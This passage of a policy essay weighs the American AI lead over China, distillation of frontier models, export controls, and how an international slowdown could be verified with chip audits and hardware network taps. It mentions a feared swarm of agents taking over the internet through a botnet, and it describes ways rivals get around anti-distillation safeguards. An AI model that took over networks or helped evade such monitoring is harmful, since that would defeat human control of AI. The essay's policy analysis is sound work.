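Checking a structural rule creates a different opportunity for abuse. Larsen and Dean's logs would link customers' accounts to transcripts of their conversations, and a government with access to those logs could spy on millions of people. Auditors don't need most of this information. They could work from totals and small samples without names, and the transcripts could stay with the company.

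## Slowing down while other countries continue

President Trump has objected that China would gain from an American slowdown. The fuller argument is that if the United States slows alone, China will take the lead and the risk will remain, but outside American control. *America First*, an August 2026 essay on whether the United States could pace AI development alone, calls China the only other country with a serious AI sector.

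The objection assumes that the American lead is short enough to lose, that Chinese developers can keep up their speed without American work to learn from, and that the Chinese government will not impose limits of its own. It concludes both that China would take the lead and that the world would be no safer, but the second could be true without the first.

### How long the American lead is

People who quote a figure for the lead are often measuring different things.

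| Estimate | What it measures | Method |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: 4 to 8 months | How far Chinese models trail now | Judgement |
| Epoch AI: about 7 months on average | The same | Comparison of publicly released models |
| ChinaTalk: 6 to 7 months | The same | Epoch's figure and similar estimates |
| ChinaTalk: 13 to 14 months | How far they would trail if they couldn't follow American work | The present gap plus what following gains them |
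| AI Futures Project: about a year | How long China would take to catch up if American work halted | Judgement |

Epoch's figure probably understates the lead. ChinaTalk points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models inside the company for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It estimates that this difference adds about two months to the lead.

IFP estimated the American lead from compute. The top American companies have roughly 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting chips that the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on past experience, IFP would expect that to produce a lead of 13 months, or a little over three months for each doubling of compute. IFP also estimates that Chinese companies recover 6.5 months by training on the outputs of American models, which leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to the gap Epoch observes.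 The agreement is reassuring, though there is little evidence on how much such training helps.

China would need longer than this to catch a leader that had stopped. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that does its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month by learning from the leader. As the gap narrows there is less left to learn, so the last stretch depends on the follower's own research and goes slowly. If the follower was keeping pace at *L* months behind and owed a share *s* of its progress to the leader, it catches up after

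−*L* ln(1 − *s*)/*s* months.

| Share of progress owed to the leader | 4 months behind | 6 months behind | 8 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| 80% | 8.0 | 12.1 | 16.1 |

The AI Futures Project's year is right only if China owes 58% of its progress to American work, assuming it is eight months behind, or 94% if it is four months behind. Gan's calibration gives 81%, but he derives that figure from the project's year, so it doesn't confirm the year.

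Even a year is little time for the work people want to do with it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If Chinese developers are about seven months behind American companies, they could build such a swarm soon after the American companies could, whatever those companies did with theirs.

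### Following the leader

The best-known way to follow a leading developer is distillation, which means collecting a stronger model's answers to many tasks and training on them. This saves much of the trial and error that the stronger model's developer went through. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic disclosed in February that Chinese companies had conducted 16 million such exchanges. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million and concentrated on agentic coding. A campaign by Alibaba that came to light in September involved 151 million.

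Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for signs of extraction. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. But Chinese resellers offer access to Anthropic's model Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their users' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Even with the reasoning hidden, a customer who asks a model to fix a program sees every edit and can run tests to see which ones worked. A rival can train a coding agent on that record, and coding is the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

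Chinese companies have other ways to follow American ones, so ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. A company that waits a few months can buy the same datasets and training tasks for far less. It can also read about techniques that American researchers have already shown to work, and spies can steal secrets or whole models.

Because Chinese companies advance partly by copying American models, delaying releases affects the American lead differently from limiting inputs. Suppose American companies kept each new model to themselves for six more months. The best public Chinese models would be only about a month behind the American ones if the delay didn't slow Chinese companies, but they would have to wait six more months for new models to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that release delays would probably sustain the true gap, which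 includes unreleased models, and might widen it. Release delays also do the least to slow development.

A limit on inputs slows the American companies themselves. Suppose they cut capabilities research from 64% of their compute to 15%, as in the example of a domestic cap. That is a reduction of a little over two doublings, which by IFP's conversion would remove about seven months of the 13-month lead that their compute advantage gives them. If distillation still closed half of the remaining gap, the lead would shrink to about three months.

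The earlier arithmetic for such a cap gives a larger loss. If compute triples each year and only compute matters, the cut sets American companies back 16 months, more than the whole lead. IFP's conversion implies that the inputs to capability grow about 13-fold a year, so it presumably counts better algorithms as well as compute. A company with fewer chips could still use better algorithms. But American companies discover most of them, so a cap on all American companies would slow algorithmic progress for China too. ChinaTalk concludes that input limits would erase a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. This is plausible, but it depends on how much China's progress would slow along with America's.

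In Gan's model, a leader that slows down stays ahead if it keeps at least 0.86% of its compute in capabilities research, because the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full-speed pace at the same date and capability. Slowing down does leave the leader less time to react. With 5% of its compute in capabilities research and 25% in safety research, the time the follower would need to catch a halted leader falls from 12 months to as little as 4.5.

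### Whether slowing alone makes anyone safer

Gan also calculates the chance that either country causes a catastrophe while the follower keeps racing. His main case assumes that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one builds AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, for instance because the winner can then defend everyone. The last column shows the chance without that assumption.

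| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger | Part of it that comes from the follower | Chance if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 13 points | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 10 points | 94% |
| Limits capabilities research to 5% of compute, with 25% for safety | 41% | 31 points | 86% |
| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 36 points | 97% |
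| Keeps its monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 47 points | 99% |

The last two rules cut the chance that the leader itself causes a catastrophe from 75% to 68% and 65%, respectively. But when a rival is racing, they make the world more dangerous than having no rule at all, because they slow the leader late in the process and let the follower catch up when its models are strongest. This gives a government acting alone a reason to slow down early, despite the good reasons earlier sections gave for slowing down late.

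The claim that the risk would remain with other countries is therefore better supported than the claim that China would take the lead. In the table, a 12-month pause appears very effective if an American victory would protect everyone from Chinese AI, and almost useless if it wouldn't. These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions that a full-speed race has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe on the leader's side and that the follower's safety research is half as productive.

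The AI Futures Project replies that racing doesn't stop China from getting dangerous AI either. American companies can't protect their models from a determined government, so China might steal superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. If the companies slowed down and used the time to improve security, their lead might be longer when it mattered most.

### Whether China would slow down too

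China already regulates AI more heavily than the United States does. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), China has the world's most extensive and detailed AI rules, including mandatory model registration and testing, and has introduced them without dramatically slowing innovation. This is evidence that the government can control its companies, but not that it would accept slower AI development.

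China's aims may matter more. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan said that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and other industries rather than build AI that matches people at everything. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy in which China copies American models and concentrates on applying them while it catches up on chips. A country with that strategy would slow down somewhat when the leader did, even without deciding to. But it might change its strategy if it saw a chance to lead.

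Neither President Trump nor President Xi Jinping has offered a limit on AI development. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his term for AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has promoted open-source AI and help for developing countries. China's news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

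The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. In September they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. They couldn't agree on a name for the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China's State Council called it the AI Dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round that month, and the governments scheduled another for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

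Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. After the Shenzhen summit he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

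None of these steps slows development or lets one side inspect the other, but they could be useful preparation. An incident channel gives officials practice at telling a rival something embarrassing, and shared testing methods would help if the two countries ever wanted a common capability threshold. The Center for American Progress had hoped for more from the September meeting. It argued that people trying to keep AI under control lack time more than chips, energy or money, and that the two governments could work together to give them more of it.

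### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and nearly everyone in this debate has a reason to want the restrictions. People who want to race see them as a way to stay ahead. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. People who want the United States to slow down alone need the restrictions even more, because a longer lead would let the country slow down for longer before China catches up.

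Supporters of an agreement have reasons both to favor and to oppose export controls on chips. The controls leave fewer chips in China for inspectors to find, and a promise to relax the controls could be used in negotiations. But the controls also push China to build a self-reliant chip industry, as Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) points out, and foreign inspectors would find it harder to trace chips that never crossed a border.

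Under the controls, China can train a competitive model and still struggle to serve customers or run many experiments at once. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains this by comparing chips to production lines. A manufacturer with few lines can still make one excellent product but can't make many or sell them cheaply. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) adds that even successful controls on training may not stop China from gaining an advantage by using AI in its factories.

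In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months to the time it takes to catch up with a leader that has stopped, while halving the rate at which it learns from the leader adds 2.9 months. That makes security and action against distillation look more worthwhile than limiting the follower's research capacity, although the comparison depends on his estimate that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader.

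American policy is inconsistent. The government licenses some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. On 16 November it also required licences to ship advanced chips to five other countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, to stop Chinese companies from using data centres there. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Beijing threatened countermeasures, and Trump suggested that the more powerful Blackwell chips might go to China in two or three years.

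### What an agreement would have to verify

An agreement could avoid most of these problems, since neither country would fall behind by keeping it. But each would have to know how many advanced chips the other had, where they were and what they were being used for. Each would also have to learn of a violation early enough to respond. Gan takes this last point from an American assessment of the START nuclear treaty. The assessment treated collecting information, judging how much a violation mattered and having countermeasures ready in time as separate tasks.

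Each country would declare its data centres, and inspectors would count the chips and compare them with sales and production records. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors could then work on site, question employees and examine the hardware by hand. Domestic auditors do similar work, but a government can deceive inspectors in ways a company can't, such as tampering with equipment before delivery or ordering its citizens to lie.

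The AI Futures Project therefore wants monitoring built into the hardware, such as network taps that measure the traffic between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering customers' questions requires much less traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers limiting the capacity of the connections between chips, so that a data centre could serve customers but would be badly suited to training. It describes research on verification as at an early stage. If the two countries needed an agreement before such equipment was ready, each might have to switch off most of its chips.

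Undeclared chips, or "dark compute", are the hardest part of verification. Suppose inspectors account for 95% of a country's chips and the rest amount to 50,000 Nvidia H100s. Running at 40% of their rated speed, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months. A site housing them would draw around 70 megawatts, making it difficult to hide but much less conspicuous than the largest AI data centres. To find it, inspectors would need informants and intelligence agencies as well as records of every chip.

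Inspection also requires giving up some secrecy. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten security. An inspector who confirms what a training run is for may learn how to copy it.

### Why an agreement has a clock

If both countries stop improving their models but keep buying chips, the gap between their models stays the same, but a secret programme takes less time the later it starts. In Gan's example, a follower that started cheating on the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen model. After a year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months. The leader would have that long to notice and restart its own work.

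In Gan's illustrative values, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0, and cheating is worth 3.2 to the cheater if the other side doesn't respond. If the other side catches the cheater in time, the cheater ends up in the open race. Cheating therefore stops being attractive when the chance of being caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32%. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors must work harder to keep the chance that high, and after 18.9 months the inspections cost more than the 1.5 that each country gains from the agreement over an open race.

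| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It can't start |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It can't start |

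Month 18.9 is too uncertain to plan a treaty around, because Gan chose the values and the inspection costs himself, but the direction of the result is more reliable. A disadvantage of waiting to negotiate is that China's compute may come closer to America's in the meantime. In this model, the two countries could also keep that gap from narrowing by freezing their stocks of chips, which would control the idle compute problem too.

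If a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, as Gan estimates, a country that caught its rival cheating on a pause would rather stay paused than race. Its threat to restart wouldn't be believable, so inspections couldn't deter cheating. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of shared safety research have made a race more survivable, and the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4.

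At the minimum level of inspection that deters cheating, a country that cheated anyway would still avoid being caught 68% of the time.

### Plan A and Plan S

In the AI Futures Project's scenario Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They keep developing AI under shared rules until 2035, pause when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Training takes place only in audited data centres, and all AI research becomes public. Publication makes cheating easier to spot, but the United States would give away more than it received.

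The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, proposes a stricter agreement in its Plan S. Under it, a coalition led by the two countries would stop the advance towards superintelligence much earlier and keep today's safe applications. It would limit the size of training runs, track chips, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide.

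No government supports either Plan A or an earlier halt. Plan A lets people study and benefit from much stronger models before the pause. But its pause starts when AI is already as good as the best human experts, and a cheater could use those models for the forbidden research. The pause would also have to last five years, far beyond the dates in Gan's examples, so it would need cheap inspections or a limit on the growth of compute. An earlier halt would leave a cheater with weaker models and further to go. But governments would have to police ideas as well as chips, and give up benefits before most of their citizens had seen the danger.

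### The inspections of 1987

Supporters of an agreement often point to nuclear arms control, and the best precedent for inspections is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in December 1987, at a time of deep distrust. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by mid-1991. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited declared sites at short notice, and kept a permanent watch outside one missile plant in each country.

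One of those plants, at Votkinsk, posed a problem much like distinguishing AI training from serving customers. It still made a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked similar to that of the banned SS-20. The Americans installed an X-ray scanner to check missiles leaving the plant. Rivals can evidently accept intrusive equipment at a sensitive site if it is used only for one narrow check, which is encouraging for network taps.

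The rest of the comparison is less favourable. The treaty banned a whole class of missile, so finding even one after the deadline proved a violation. Chips have enormous civilian value, and no plausible agreement would ban them all, so finding one wouldn't prove a violation. Under the treaty, inspectors could visit only declared sites, and each side relied on satellites to monitor the rest of the other's territory. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but can't show what its chips are doing.

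The greatest difference is the time available to respond to a violation. Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001. According to the United States, Russia began flight-testing a banned cruise missile later that decade, but Washington didn't accuse it publicly until 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. Europe could tolerate such a slow response because a few illegal missiles couldn't be used to design better ones. Two years into Gan's pause, a secret AI programme would need less than six months to catch up.
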